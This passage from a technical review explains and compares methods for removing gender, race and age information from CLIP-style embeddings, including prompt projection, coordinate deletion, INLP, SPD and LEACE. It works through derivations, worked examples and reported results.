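The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. $A^\top z$ lists the dot products of $z$ with the prompts. The factor $(A^\top A)^{-1}$ corrects for overlap between the prompts, so that content they share isn't counted several times. Multiplying by $A$ gives the part of $z$ that some combination of the prompts can reproduce. Subtracting that part from $z$ leaves a vector at right angles to every prompt.

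Bolukbasi's method uses the differences within pairs, whereas the columns of $A$ are whole prompts. $P_0$ therefore deletes the prompts' entire span (all their linear combinations), including whatever "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman" have in common.

CLIP also has no equivalent of the list of exempt words, because users can type any sentence. A matrix applied to every query also removes "woman" from "a woman firefighter". *SANER* (2024) describes this loss as a general problem with projection methods. *BendVLM* (Gerych, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) suggests detecting such queries and leaving them unedited.

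### An example with four numbers

An invented example shows how much depends on what goes into $A$. Suppose embeddings have only four coordinates, which stand for person, gender, age and job. Two prompts and a query have these embeddings, all of length 1:

- "female" = (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0)
- "male" = (0.8, −0.6, 0, 0)
- "nurse" = (0.5, 0.5, 0.1, 0.7)

The difference between "female" and "male" is (0, 1.2, 0, 0), which lies entirely on the gender axis. Projecting it out of "nurse" sets the gender coordinate to 0 and changes nothing else.

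When $A$ contains both prompts, their dot products with "nurse" are 0.7 and 0.1, and their dot product with each other is 0.28. After correcting for this overlap, the combination of the prompts closest to "nurse" is about 0.73 times "female" minus 0.10 times "male", which equals (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). Subtracting it from "nurse" removes the person coordinate as well as the gender coordinate.

| "nurse" | Person | Gender | Age | Job | Dot product with "female" | Dot product with "male" |
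|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Difference removed | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Span removed | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

Both edits make the query equally similar to "female" and "male", so a bias score that compares only those two similarities would rate the edits the same. The edits can still produce different search results. For example, a search might rank a photograph of a nurse at work, (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7), against one of medical equipment with nobody in it, (0, 0, 0, 1). With the difference removed, the nurse photograph scores 0.85 and the equipment photograph 0.70. With the span removed, the nurse photograph scores 0.50 and the equipment photograph ranks first.

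Chuang and colleagues used two demographic test sets, FairFace and CelebA, which cannot reveal this mistake because every image in them shows a person.

The damage is harder to see in real embeddings because no coordinate stands for "person" and the difference between two prompts may include attributes other than gender, such as typical hair length. Both edits also shorten the vector, which a rotation would avoid.

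### Calibration with paired prompts

Chuang and colleagues were concerned with a different weakness of $P_0$, namely that a handful of prompts may describe an attribute badly. They therefore added pairs of prompts that should mean the same thing once the attribute is gone, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". Suppose there are $n$ such pairs, and let $d_k$ be the difference between the two embeddings in pair $k$. The calibrated matrix $P$ minimises

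$$\|P-P_0\|^2+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\|P\,d_k\|^2.$$

The first term keeps $P$ close to the plain projection, and the second penalises any difference that remains between the male and the female version of a prompt. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance, and Chuang and colleagues used 1,000 for classification and retrieval. Setting the derivative to zero gives one linear equation, whose solution is

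$$P^*=P_0\left(I+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}d_k\,d_k^\top\right)^{-1}.$$

The inverse matrix shrinks a query along the directions in which the pairs differ. With a single pair, it divides the component along $d_1$ by $1+\lambda\|d_1\|^2$ and leaves components orthogonal to $d_1$ unchanged. If the two prompts have a cosine similarity of 0.9, their squared distance is 0.2, and $\lambda=1000$ divides the component by 201. Chuang and colleagues prove that this matrix also solves the problem of keeping the new vector as close as possible to the original query while making it nearly equally similar to both prompts in each pair.

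Calibration only removes more than $P_0$ does. It cannot bring back what $P_0$ deletes, because $P_0$ still applies to the result. In the four-number example, calibrating with the pair "female" and "male" changes nothing, since their difference already lies in the deleted span. Pairs such as "male doctor" and "female doctor" help because their difference may point partly outside that span.

Without $P_0$, the inverse matrix turns "nurse" into almost exactly (0.5, 0, 0.1, 0.7), which is the result of removing only the difference. Calibration by itself is therefore a soft version of Bolukbasi's edit.

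### Results on hair colour, birds and faces

Chuang and colleagues tested two versions of CLIP, one with a ResNet-50 image encoder and one with the larger ViT-L/14. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Test and image encoder | Unedited | Plain projection | Calibrated projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 75.9 (82.3) | 61.4 (86.4) | 82.2 (84.4) |
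| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 72.8 (87.6) | 71.1 (87.0) | 76.1 (86.2) |
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 39.6 (77.3) | 48.1 (83.6) | 74.0 (78.7) |
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 45.3 (84.4) | uncertain | 68.8 (84.5) |

The Waterbirds entry is uncertain because the paper prints the same three numbers (61.4, 86.4 and a gap of 25.0) for ResNet-50 on CelebA. The CelebA numbers appear again in a separate comparison, so the Waterbirds entry is more likely to be the copying error.

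On CelebA with ResNet-50, plain projection was meant to remove a gender bias, but it lowered worst-group accuracy by 14.5 points while raising average accuracy by 4.1. A shift in the boundary between the two classes could explain both changes. Most people in CelebA are not blond, so a classifier that predicts "dark hair" more often gets more images right overall but misclassifies more blond people.

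Calibration raised worst-group accuracy above the unedited model's in all four tests. The gains are large on Waterbirds but less certain on CelebA (6.3 and 3.3 points), because the worst group there may be the small group of blond men. Training a small network on labelled CelebA data does better, reaching 90.0% with ResNet-50, but unlike the prompt method, it needs data and labels.

Chuang and colleagues also ran the calibration without $P_0$. On CelebA with ResNet-50, this reached 81.6%, against 82.2% for the full method. Nearly all of the benefit for gender therefore came from the paired differences, and $P_0$, the part that risks deleting "person", added almost nothing. On Waterbirds, calibration alone reached 55.6% and plain projection 48.1%, while the combination reached 74.0%, so both parts mattered. They suggest that gender is relatively easy to describe in prompts. Backgrounds are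 more varied, and the Waterbirds prompts had to mention forests, mountains, beaches and ports.

The retrieval test used ten neutral queries on FairFace. With ViT-B/32, projection with calibration reduced gender MaxSkew@1000 from 0.206 to 0.102, while plain projection reduced it only to 0.146. ViT-L/14 also started at 0.206, but projection with calibration barely changed it, to 0.200. Plain projection raised it to 0.349, so the majority gender's share of the results grew from about 61% to about 71%.

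For race, by contrast, calibration reduced MaxSkew from 0.743 to 0.638 with ViT-B/32 and from 0.768 to 0.461 with ViT-L/14. In the second case, the leading group's share fell from about 31% to 23%. Age skew also fell with both models, but only from 0.703 to 0.662 with ViT-L/14. Prompts that work for one model or attribute may therefore not work for another.

### How much the wording matters

Two pairs of prompts were enough for the CelebA result, but the prompts had to name the classes. One pair was "a male celebrity with dark hair" and "a female celebrity with dark hair", and the other was the same with blond hair. When Chuang and colleagues left out the class names, worst-group accuracy dropped from 82.2% to 52.8%, below the 75.9% measured without editing. This is a serious restriction for search, because an operator can write pairs in advance for a classifier's fixed list of classes but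 not for queries that nobody anticipated.

The result also suggests that CLIP encodes gender somewhat differently depending on context. Gerych and colleagues argue, for example, that the direction from "a male nurse" to "a female nurse" need not match the one from "a baby boy" to "a baby girl".

Synonyms also matter, though less. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* uses a language model to insert each group into the query and then rephrase the result, for example as "a male doctor", "a man doctor" and "a masculine doctor". It averages the embeddings for each group and takes the differences between the averages as the attribute's directions. On Flickr30K, unedited CLIP had a gender MaxSkew@1000 of 0.203. Directions from all the phrasings together reduced this to 0.118. The single basic phrasing achieved about four fifths of that reduction,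 reaching 0.134, and the rephrasings alone reached 0.141. Replacing the language model with either of two others made almost no difference.

### Editing only the text

Chuang and colleagues leave image embeddings alone. For plain projection this matters less than it might seem. $P_0$ is symmetric, and applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once, so for a text $t$ and an image $x$

$$(P_0t)\cdot x=t\cdot(P_0x)=(P_0t)\cdot(P_0x).$$

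Editing the text embedding, the image embedding or both gives the same score. Scaling the edited text embedding back to length 1 multiplies all of a query's scores by the same number, so the ranking doesn't change. The choice of which to edit matters only if the operator rescales the edited image embeddings, uses different directions for them, or removes only part of the attribute.

*A Closed-Form Solution* removes only part of the attribute component. On Flickr30K, MaxSkew was 0.133 after editing only the text, 0.134 after editing only the images, and 0.118 after editing both. This is expected, because the attribute term in a score is the product of a text coordinate and an image coordinate, so shrinking both reduces it more than shrinking one.

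A more basic problem is that the direction comes from text, while the bias appears in scores between text and images. A query treats male and female doctors alike, on average, if it is equally similar to the average image embedding of each group, which requires it to be orthogonal to the difference between those two averages. Projection makes the query orthogonal to the prompts instead, and Gerych and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee equal similarity to the two groups of images. In their illustration, the query "doctor" is closer to images of male doctors than to images of female doctors by an average distance of 0.10, and projection reduces the gap to 0.05.

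Chuang and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they generated images from edited prompts. They made "a photo of a doctor" equally similar to the male and the female prompt, but Stable Diffusion's images were still biased. The image generator was trained on a different dataset from CLIP's and had its own biases. To balance the output, they had to shift the embedding slightly towards "female". *BioPro* (2025) also finds that the favoured gender can remain more likely after projection, and adds a term that pushes prompts towards the other gender.

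Gender balance improved modestly in two tests across a range of professions. Chuang and colleagues computed one calibration matrix from 80 job titles and tested it on 20 others, with people labelling 25 images per job. The deviation from an even gender split fell from 0.472 to 0.372. If the labels had two values, the more common gender's average share fell from about 83% to 76%. The edit did little for race in jobs such as mathematician, which Chuang and colleagues attributed to strong associations with historical figures. *A Closed-Form Solution* repeated the gender test on a later version of Stable Diffusion, with 34 occupations and automatic labels. The deviation fell from 0.479 to 0.396 with plain projection and to 0.415 with calibration. Again assuming two label values, the more common gender's share fell from about 84% to 78% and 79% respectively.

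### Retests by other researchers

Gerych and colleagues tested both of Chuang's edits with harsher queries, using negative words such as "delinquent" and "terrorist". They measured MaxSkew relative to the share of each gender in each dataset.

| Images and model | Unedited | Plain projection | Calibrated projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace, ViT-B/16 | 0.338 | 0.520 | 0.606 |
| FairFace, ViT-L/14 | 0.300 | 0.155 | 0.166 |
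| UTKFace, ViT-B/16 | 0.308 | 0.384 | 0.447 |
| UTKFace, ViT-L/14 | 0.166 | 0.200 | 0.166 |
| CelebA, ViT-B/16 | 0.749 | 0.284 | 0.296 |
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 0.702 | 0.291 | 0.223 |

UTKFace is another collection of labelled faces. On FairFace the pattern is the reverse of the one in the original paper, where the smaller model improved and ViT-L/14 did not. Neither set of results refutes the other, because the smaller models and the queries differ. Together they show that a fixed set of prompts can halve gender skew in one setting and nearly double it in another. Calibration was also no more reliable than plain projection in these tests.

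*A Closed-Form Solution* attributes part of the problem to removing the prompts' whole span. It argues that, as in the four-number example, prompts such as "a photo of a female doctor" contain "doctor" as well as "female", so projecting out whole prompts deletes content that the query needs. In its tests on Flickr30K with ViT-L/14, plain projection reduced gender MaxSkew from 0.203 to 0.141 but lowered Recall@5 from 91.0% to 84.4%. The paper's own method, which removes only the differences between prompts, reduced MaxSkew to 0.118 with a recall of 90.4%. On MS-COCO, where the groups combined gender and skin tone, plain projection lowered recall by 9.3 points and did not reduce skew.

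These numbers support the argument but don't prove it, because the two methods also differ in how they phrase the prompts, whether they edit images, and how much of the attribute they remove. The paper reports no recall for a version that changes only the choice between span and difference. Chuang's own test of calibration without $P_0$ comes closer to isolating that choice, and its result for gender also supports the argument.

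*A Closed-Form Solution* compared methods that get directions from words with methods that use labelled images, and found no consistent fairness advantage for using demographic labels. On Flickr30K, the best method with labels had a MaxSkew of 0.117, and the paper's own label-free method had 0.118. Several of the labelled methods had been trained on close-up faces and did poorly on photographs of whole scenes. Prompts are not tied to one kind of photograph, but they capture only what their writer thinks to mention, whereas methods such as Zhao and colleagues' look for every direction from which a linear classifier can predict the attribute.

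## Removing coordinates and directions learned from labelled images

Labelled images let an operator find a demographic attribute in the embeddings without choosing words to describe it. The operator embeds photographs of people whose gender annotators have recorded, and a program finds how the groups' embeddings differ. One early method for CLIP selected individual coordinates, the numbers that make up an embedding. Later methods look for directions, which combine many coordinates.

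### Deleting single coordinates

Wang and colleagues call their method CLIP-clip. For each coordinate $V_i$ of the image embeddings, they estimate its mutual information with the gender label $g$, which can be male, female or neutral:

$$I(V_i;g)=\sum_{g}\int p(v,g)\,\log\frac{p(v,g)}{p(v)\,p(g)}\,dv.$$

Mutual information is 0 if a coordinate's value doesn't help predict the label, and it increases the more the value helps. Wang and colleagues rank the coordinates by mutual information, delete the top 100 from both image and text embeddings, and compute cosine similarities from the roughly 400 that remain.

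| Test images | Bias@10 before | Bias@10 after | Recall@1 before | Recall@1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO, 1,000 images | 0.2648 | 0.2057 | 48.2% | 46.1% |
| MS-COCO, 5,000 images | 0.2131 | 0.1611 | 28.7% | 27.3% |
| Flickr30K | 0.3586 | 0.2951 | 67.2% | 63.9% |

On the smaller MS-COCO set, men's share of the gendered results fell slightly, from about 63% to about 60%, with a small loss in recall. Deleting more coordinates soon reduced recall much further. With 400 deleted, Recall@1 dropped to 11.3% and the bias scores became erratic.

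Because those gender labels come from captions, Wang and colleagues also used Google image results for 100 occupations, with gender labels from crowd workers. For each occupation, they compared the average similarity of its name to images of men and to images of women. The mean absolute difference fell from 0.0111 to 0.0064. The difference grew for "doctor" and "police officer", but stayed below 0.01 for both.

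### Replacing coordinates with neutral values

Jung and colleagues object that CLIP-clip scores each coordinate on its own, so it can miss coordinates that reveal gender only in combination. Deleting coordinates also shortens the vector, but a caption generator built on CLIP needs a fixed length. Replacing the deleted coordinates with zeros restores the length but can produce vectors unlike any that CLIP would output.

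Jung and colleagues' alternative is Selective Feature Imputation for Debiasing (SFID). They train a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict gender from 20,000 FairFace embeddings. SFID selects the 50 coordinates that contribute most to the forest's predictions. Jung and colleagues then run the forest on 10,000 other images and keep those it classifies with a confidence of 0.7 or less. They average the embeddings of these ambiguous images to get a neutral value for each selected coordinate, and SFID substitutes these values in every embedding. For the text encoder, they repeat the procedure with biographies labelled by gender.

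An image generator should still obey prompts that specify a gender, such as "a photo of a man who works as a nurse". For these, Jung and colleagues fill the coordinates with averages from examples that the forest confidently assigns to that gender.

They compared the neutral values with zeros and random noise on XVLM, another vision-language model.

| Values written into the coordinates | Recall@1, Flickr30K | Classification accuracy, FACET | Skew@100, Flickr30K |
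|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited) | 81.4% | 55.7% | 0.446 |
| Neutral values | 73.8% | 53.7% | 0.041 |
| Zeros | 71.6% | 54.7% | 0.223 |
| Random noise | 68.3% | 42.9% | 0.446 |

Noise is clearly a bad choice. Neutral values did better than zeros in retrieval but slightly worse in classification. Ten runs on different subsets reduced skew from 0.236 to 0.203 on average, so the fall to 0.041 is not typical.

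The choice of neutral value should matter little for search. A coordinate with the same value in every image adds the same amount to every image's dot product with a given query, so it cannot change the images' ranking. Zeros and neutral values can produce different rankings only because cosine similarity also divides by each vector's length.

### Does CLIP store gender in particular coordinates?

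How well SFID works depends on how accurate its assumptions are about where CLIP stores an attribute. Zhao and colleagues tested three of these assumptions on the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, whose embeddings have 512 coordinates. They selected 100 coordinates per attribute, which is the default in SFID's published code, although the SFID paper uses 50.

Overwriting the coordinates for gender could also affect race and age, because the attributes share some coordinates. Zhao and colleagues trained a separate forest for each attribute on FairFace. Of the top 100 coordinates for gender, 31 were also in the top 100 for age and 37 in the top 100 for race. Age and race shared 20. Two random sets of 100 would share about 19.5, so gender overlaps with both age and race well above chance, but age and race overlap with each other only about as much as expected by chance. Even so, overwriting the gender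 coordinates lowered the accuracy of probes for race and age by less than half a percentage point.

SFID learns its gender coordinates from FairFace and applies them to other datasets, which also assumes that the same coordinates encode gender in every dataset. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the ranking on FACET, 24 of the top 50 gender coordinates were the same, about five times as many as expected by chance, and 40 of the top 100 were the same. The most important coordinates therefore transfer fairly well, but the lower-ranked ones much less so.

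The most damaging result challenges the assumption that a limited set of coordinates holds most of the information about gender. Zhao and colleagues overwrote 100 coordinates and trained a new linear probe on the edited embeddings. The probe identified gender with an accuracy of 0.940, compared with 0.947 before the edit. Accuracy fell from 0.714 to 0.709 for race and from 0.602 to 0.596 for age. Jung and colleagues had reported very low accuracy after SFID, but that was in an illustration using the two most important coordinates, which SFID turns into constants.

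Removing 100 coordinates can leave gender easy to predict if many coordinates each carry a little information about it. Suppose that the averages for men and women differ by only 0.2 standard deviations in each of 512 coordinates, and that the coordinates vary independently. A cut-off on one coordinate then classifies 54% of people correctly. A probe that adds up all 512 classifies 98.8% correctly, and one that adds up the 412 left after the removal still classifies 97.9% correctly.

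There is also little reason to expect gender to line up with single coordinates. CLIP's training loss depends only on dot products between image and text embeddings. Rotating both sets of embeddings in the same way changes the coordinates but not the dot products, so the loss stays the same.

SFID can still make search results more balanced. With ViT-B/32, it lowered Skew@100 on Flickr30K from 0.172 to 0.074, although gender remained almost as easy to predict. It may suit an operator who wants fairer rankings but doesn't need to hide gender from anyone who has the vectors.

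### Learning directions one classifier at a time

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) replaces coordinates with directions that a classifier finds. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed it for word and text embeddings. For two groups it works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute. It has a weight vector $w$ and scores an embedding by $w\cdot x$ plus a constant.
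2. Subtract from every embedding its component along $w$, so that $x$ becomes $x-\frac{x\cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\,w$. The classifier now gives every embedding the same score.
3. Train a new classifier on the edited embeddings and repeat, until a new classifier can do no better than always guessing the larger group.

Repeating the projection is necessary because the attribute usually shows up along several directions, and a new classifier can use any that remain. Each new weight vector is at right angles to the earlier ones, so the series is equivalent to a single projection that removes all the directions together.

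Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on word embeddings, labelling words as male, female or neutral by their position along the "he" minus "she" direction. A linear classifier told male from female words with 100% accuracy before the edit and 49.3% after 35 rounds. Removing ten learned directions lowered accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten hand-picked ones, the differences within Bolukbasi's word pairs, lowered it only to 80.7%. This is good evidence for learning directions from labels when the aim is to hide an attribute.

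The damage to other content depends on how strongly the attribute correlates with what is being predicted. Ravfogel and colleagues predicted whether tweets were happy or sad, and varied how strongly sentiment correlated with the writer's dialect, a stand-in for race. When dialect and sentiment were unrelated, removing dialect lowered accuracy from 76% to 75%. When 80% of happy tweets came from one group and 80% of sad tweets from the other, accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. The classifier probably reached 84% partly by using dialect as a clue to sentiment, so not all of that drop reflects damage to other content.

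### Subspace Projection Debiasing

Zhao and colleagues' own method, Subspace Projection Debiasing (SPD), brings INLP to vision-language models. It usually stops after a fixed number of directions, long before a probe is down to chance. SPD also borrows the neutral average from SFID. If the rows of $U$ are the removed directions, each at right angles to the others and of length 1, and $\bar{x}_{\text{low}}$ is the average embedding of the images that a random forest finds ambiguous, the edited embedding is

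$$x''=x-U^\top U\,x+U^\top U\,\bar{x}_{\text{low}}.$$

The middle term removes the image's own component along the chosen directions. The last term adds back the component of the ambiguous average. This component is the same for every image, so adding it does not help a linear probe tell the embeddings apart.

The neutral average is meant to keep edited vectors close to the region that real embeddings occupy, but its benefit is small. When Zhao and colleagues left it out, the gap between men and women barely changed, and accuracy on FACET's occupations fell by 1.28 points for CLIP with ResNet-50, 0.60 for XVLM and 0.25 for CLIP with ViT-B/32, with standard deviations of about half a point or more.

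The number of directions matters much more. The table shows the accuracy of new linear probes on FairFace after SPD removed 1, 5 or 10 directions for one attribute.

| Directions removed | Gender probe | Race probe | Age probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.947 | 0.714 | 0.602 |
| 1 for gender | 0.929 | 0.714 | 0.602 |
| 5 for gender | 0.677 | 0.715 | 0.601 |
| 10 for gender | 0.593 | 0.715 | 0.598 |
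| 1 for race | 0.947 | 0.715 | 0.603 |
| 5 for race | 0.947 | 0.275 | 0.599 |
| 10 for race | 0.683 | 0.191 | 0.475 |
| 1 for age | 0.947 | 0.715 | 0.602 |
| 5 for age | 0.940 | 0.696 | 0.300 |
| 10 for age | 0.555 | 0.308 | 0.296 |
| Random guess | 0.500 | 0.143 | 0.111 |

Removing five gender directions takes away much of the gender information a linear probe can use and leaves race and age almost intact. Zhao and colleagues removed five directions in all their other tests because, they argue, removing ten does too much damage to other attributes. This is true of the race and age directions but not of the gender directions, where removing ten instead of five does almost no further damage to race and age. Removing ten race directions lowers the gender probe's score to 0.683, about as far as removing five gender directions does. Going from five to ten age directions hardly affects age but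 destroys most of the information about race.

Retrieval results give a better reason to stop at five directions. When Zhao and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on Flickr30K, removing five directions instead of one lowered Skew@100 from 0.161 to 0.118 and barely changed Recall@1, which went from 57.1% to 57.0%. Removing ten left skew almost the same, at 0.117, but lowered recall to 55.3%. The skew scores vary a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 0.08 to 0.10, so the exact turning point is uncertain.

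In the probe table, removing ten age directions lowers the gender probe's score to 0.555, further than removing ten gender directions does, which is hard to explain. Zhao and colleagues attribute such losses to entanglement between attributes. Another possible explanation is that the table lists the number of INLP rounds rather than single directions. By the paper's formulas, a round for nine age groups can remove up to nine directions, so ten rounds could remove up to 90. The comparison between attributes would then be unequal.

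### Why one direction can be enough

Because removing a single direction had only a weak effect, Zhao and colleagues conclude that CLIP spreads gender over several. But *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure), by Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), proves that removing one direction, the difference between two groups' average embeddings, is enough to prevent any linear predictor from telling the groups apart on the data used for fitting.

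They call an attribute linearly guarded if no linear predictor of it achieves a lower loss than the best constant guess. Their main theorem is that this happens exactly when all groups have the same average embedding.

Suppose first that every group has the same average embedding $\mu$. Let $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$ be any linear predictor, scored with a convex loss such as squared error or the log loss of logistic regression. Because the loss is convex, replacing the predictions for one group by their average never increases that group's average loss. Because $f$ is linear, that average is $w\cdot\mu+b$, which is the same for every group. Guessing this constant for every input therefore does at least as well as $f$.

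Now suppose that the averages differ, with $\mu_F$ for women, $\mu_M$ for men and a share $p$ of women. The best constant guess is that each person is a woman with probability $p$. At that guess, where $w=0$, the slope of the log loss with respect to $w$ is

$$-p(1-p)\,(\mu_F-\mu_M).$$

This is not zero, so a small step of $w$ towards $\mu_F-\mu_M$ lowers the loss, and a linear predictor can beat the constant guess.

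To guard gender, an edit therefore has to remove the difference $\delta=\mu_F-\mu_M$. The simplest way is to project it out, as with a direction found from words. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) compared this single projection with 35 rounds of INLP on word embeddings. The single projection guarded gender about equally well and disturbed the words' nearest neighbours less, although INLP scored better on a standard test of stereotyped associations.

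### LEACE, the smallest edit that equalises the averages

Many linear edits equalise the group averages, and LEACE is the one that moves the embeddings least. Let $\mu$ be the average of all embeddings and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, whose entries are the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair. Suppose the edit subtracts $Q(x-\mu)$ from each embedding $x$, for some matrix $Q$. This changes the difference between the group averages from $\delta$ to $\delta-Q\delta$, so the averages become equal if $Q\delta=\delta$.

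The rows of $Q$ can be found one at a time. Row $q_i$ determines the change in coordinate $i$. The mean squared change is $q_i^\top\Sigma q_i$, and the condition on the row is $q_i\cdot\delta=\delta_i$. The method of Lagrange multipliers gives the smallest change that meets the condition:

$$q_i=\frac{\delta_i}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\Sigma^{-1}\delta.$$

Stacking the rows gives the LEACE edit for two groups:

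$$r(x)=x-\frac{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta.$$

The fraction estimates how far an image lies towards the women's average, and the edit subtracts that multiple of $\delta$. The derivation minimises the change in each coordinate separately, and it also works if the axes are rotated first. LEACE is therefore the smallest edit under every squared distance that assigns fixed weights to directions, including the ordinary one.

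Ordinary projection uses $\delta$ both to measure gender and to remove it. LEACE also removes gender along $\delta$, but measures it along $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, which gives less weight to coordinates that vary a lot for other reasons. This is called an oblique projection.

For example, suppose the embeddings have two coordinates and half the people are women. The women's average is (1, 1) and the men's is (−1, −1), so $\delta=(2,2)$. Within each group, the coordinates are uncorrelated, and the first has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 9. The first coordinate therefore predicts gender much better than the second. For an image at $(u_1,u_2)$, ordinary projection subtracts $0.5u_1+0.5u_2$ from both coordinates, while LEACE subtracts $0.9u_1+0.1u_2$.

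An image at (0, 3) is high on the second coordinate, probably for a reason unrelated to gender. Projection moves it to (−1.5, 1.5), while LEACE moves it only to (−0.3, 2.7). Both edits move the two group averages to (0, 0), but the mean squared change over all images is 7 for projection and 3.8 for LEACE.

The same example shows why INLP needs more than one round. If its classifier is a least-squares regression, the first weight vector points along (9, 1), the best direction for measuring gender. Removing that direction leaves about 62% of the distance between the group averages. A second round removes the rest, but it also removes all that remains of the embeddings, since they have only two coordinates.

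With more than two groups, $\delta$ becomes a set of differences. Let $\Sigma_{xz}$ hold the covariances between the embedding coordinates and the group labels, and let $W=(\Sigma^{1/2})^+$, where the plus sign denotes a generalised inverse. The full formula is

$$r(x)=x-W^+P_{W\Sigma_{xz}}W(x-\mu),$$

where $P_{W\Sigma_{xz}}$ projects onto the directions spanned by the columns of $W\Sigma_{xz}$. From right to left, the formula centres the embedding, rescales the space so that all directions vary equally, picks out the part that is correlated with the groups, undoes the rescaling and subtracts the result. It removes at most one dimension fewer than there are groups, so six for FairFace's seven racial categories.

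Belrose and colleagues compared LEACE with INLP by erasing 18 parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the language model BERT. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 over 20 rounds and still left a classifier able to predict the part of speech better than by guessing the most common one.

They also erased gender from BERT embeddings of short biographies. This reduced a profession classifier's accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical difference in recall between men and women from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the classifier on the erased embeddings, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the recall gap widened to 0.158. Linear guardedness therefore does not prevent a new classifier from treating men and women differently.

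### R-LACE and SPLINCE

Before LEACE, *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) proved that, for linear regression, INLP can remove more directions than necessary, and that the best single direction to remove is the covariance between the embeddings and the attribute. For two groups, that is the direction of $\delta$.

For classifiers they had no such formula, so they proposed R-LACE, which fixes the number of directions $k$ in advance and searches for the best ones together. It sets up a contest between a predictor with weights $\theta$ and a projection $P$ that removes $k$ directions:

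$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{P}\;\sum_{i}\ell\bigl(z_i,\;\theta^\top P x_i\bigr).$$

Here $z_i$ is the attribute of person $i$ and $\ell$ is the classifier's loss. R-LACE alternates between adjusting $\theta$ to predict the attribute better and adjusting $P$ to make prediction harder. Searching over projections directly is difficult because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. R-LACE therefore also allows such averages during the search, which makes the set of permitted matrices convex.

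Compared with INLP, R-LACE lets the operator choose how many directions to remove. In Belrose and colleagues' test on the biographies, R-LACE hid gender almost completely with a small edit, while LEACE hid it completely and ran about a hundred times faster. If the aim is only linear guarding, there is now little reason to prefer R-LACE.

LEACE minimises the change to the embeddings without regard to what they are for. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a condition about the task. Their method is now known as SPLINCE, though the paper first called it SPLICE. If $y$ is the task label, such as profession, the matrix $P$ that multiplies the centred embeddings has to satisfy

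$$P\,\Sigma_{xz}=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad P\,\Sigma_{xy}=\Sigma_{xy}.$$

The left equation guards the attribute, as in LEACE. The right one preserves the covariance between the embeddings and the task label. For a yes/no task such as recognising nurses, this leaves the difference between the average embeddings of nurses and non-nurses unchanged. SPLINCE uses the matrix that satisfies both conditions while changing the embeddings least. No solution exists if the attribute and the task depend on the same direction.

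Holstege and colleagues also prove a limit on the benefit. If two projections delete the same directions, new linear classifiers trained on their outputs without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) make identical predictions. SPLINCE, LEACE and ordinary projection along $\delta$ all delete the same directions, so the choice between them makes no difference in that case. The choice matters if the new classifier is trained with regularisation, or if the original classifier is kept.

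Zero-shot classification with CLIP involves no retraining, because the text embeddings serve as fixed weights. SPLINCE could therefore be useful, but it needs task labels, which a search engine that accepts any query does not have. It can also preserve too much. If most nurses in the data are women, the difference between nurses and other people includes part of the gender difference, which SPLINCE has to keep as a feature of nurses.

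A recent comparison shows how much erasure can reduce accuracy when the attribute and the task are closely linked. In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) erased the background from Waterbirds images embedded with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, not CLIP. They used settings at which a linear probe could recover little of the background. The table shows accuracy for the worst-performing group, alongside results from a test that erased gender from biographies.

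| Method | Waterbirds images | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 56.5% | 78.8% |
| INLP | 27.9% | 59.5% |
| LEACE | 13.7% | 59.5% |
| R-LACE | 14.6% | 59.5% |
| SPLINCE | 13.7% | 59.0% |

Every method greatly reduced the worst group's accuracy. Backgrounds and birds nearly always match in the Waterbirds training data, so the average images with water and land backgrounds differ mostly in ways that also separate waterbirds from landbirds. Equalising the two averages therefore removes much of the information about the bird. SPLINCE scored the same as LEACE on the images, as Holstege and colleagues' theorem predicts for a retrained classifier.

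Pont and Garth got much better results by training a transformation to separate the background from the bird type before erasing anything. LEACE then reached 74.5% on Waterbirds, but the transformation needs labels for both the attribute and the task. Results without it may also be less poor for gender in everyday photographs, where few activities are as strongly tied to gender as the birds are to their backgrounds.

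### What the linear guarantee covers

LEACE's guarantee is exact, but it applies only to convex losses, linear predictors and the data used for fitting.

Convex losses include log loss and squared error but not accuracy, the share of correct answers. A classifier can therefore beat chance on accuracy even when the group averages are equal. Suppose nine out of ten men have a coordinate of +1 and the tenth has −9, while nine out of ten women have −1 and the tenth has +9. Both averages are 0, so no linear predictor can improve on a constant guess under log loss, but a cut-off at 0 classifies 90% of people correctly. Real embeddings are unlikely to be this lopsided, but a probe slightly above chance does not prove that the LEACE implementation is wrong.

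Nonlinear predictors can still use other differences between the groups. After 35 rounds of INLP, for example, a small neural network still recovered the gender of the words Ravfogel and colleagues tested with 85% accuracy, while a linear classifier did no better than chance.

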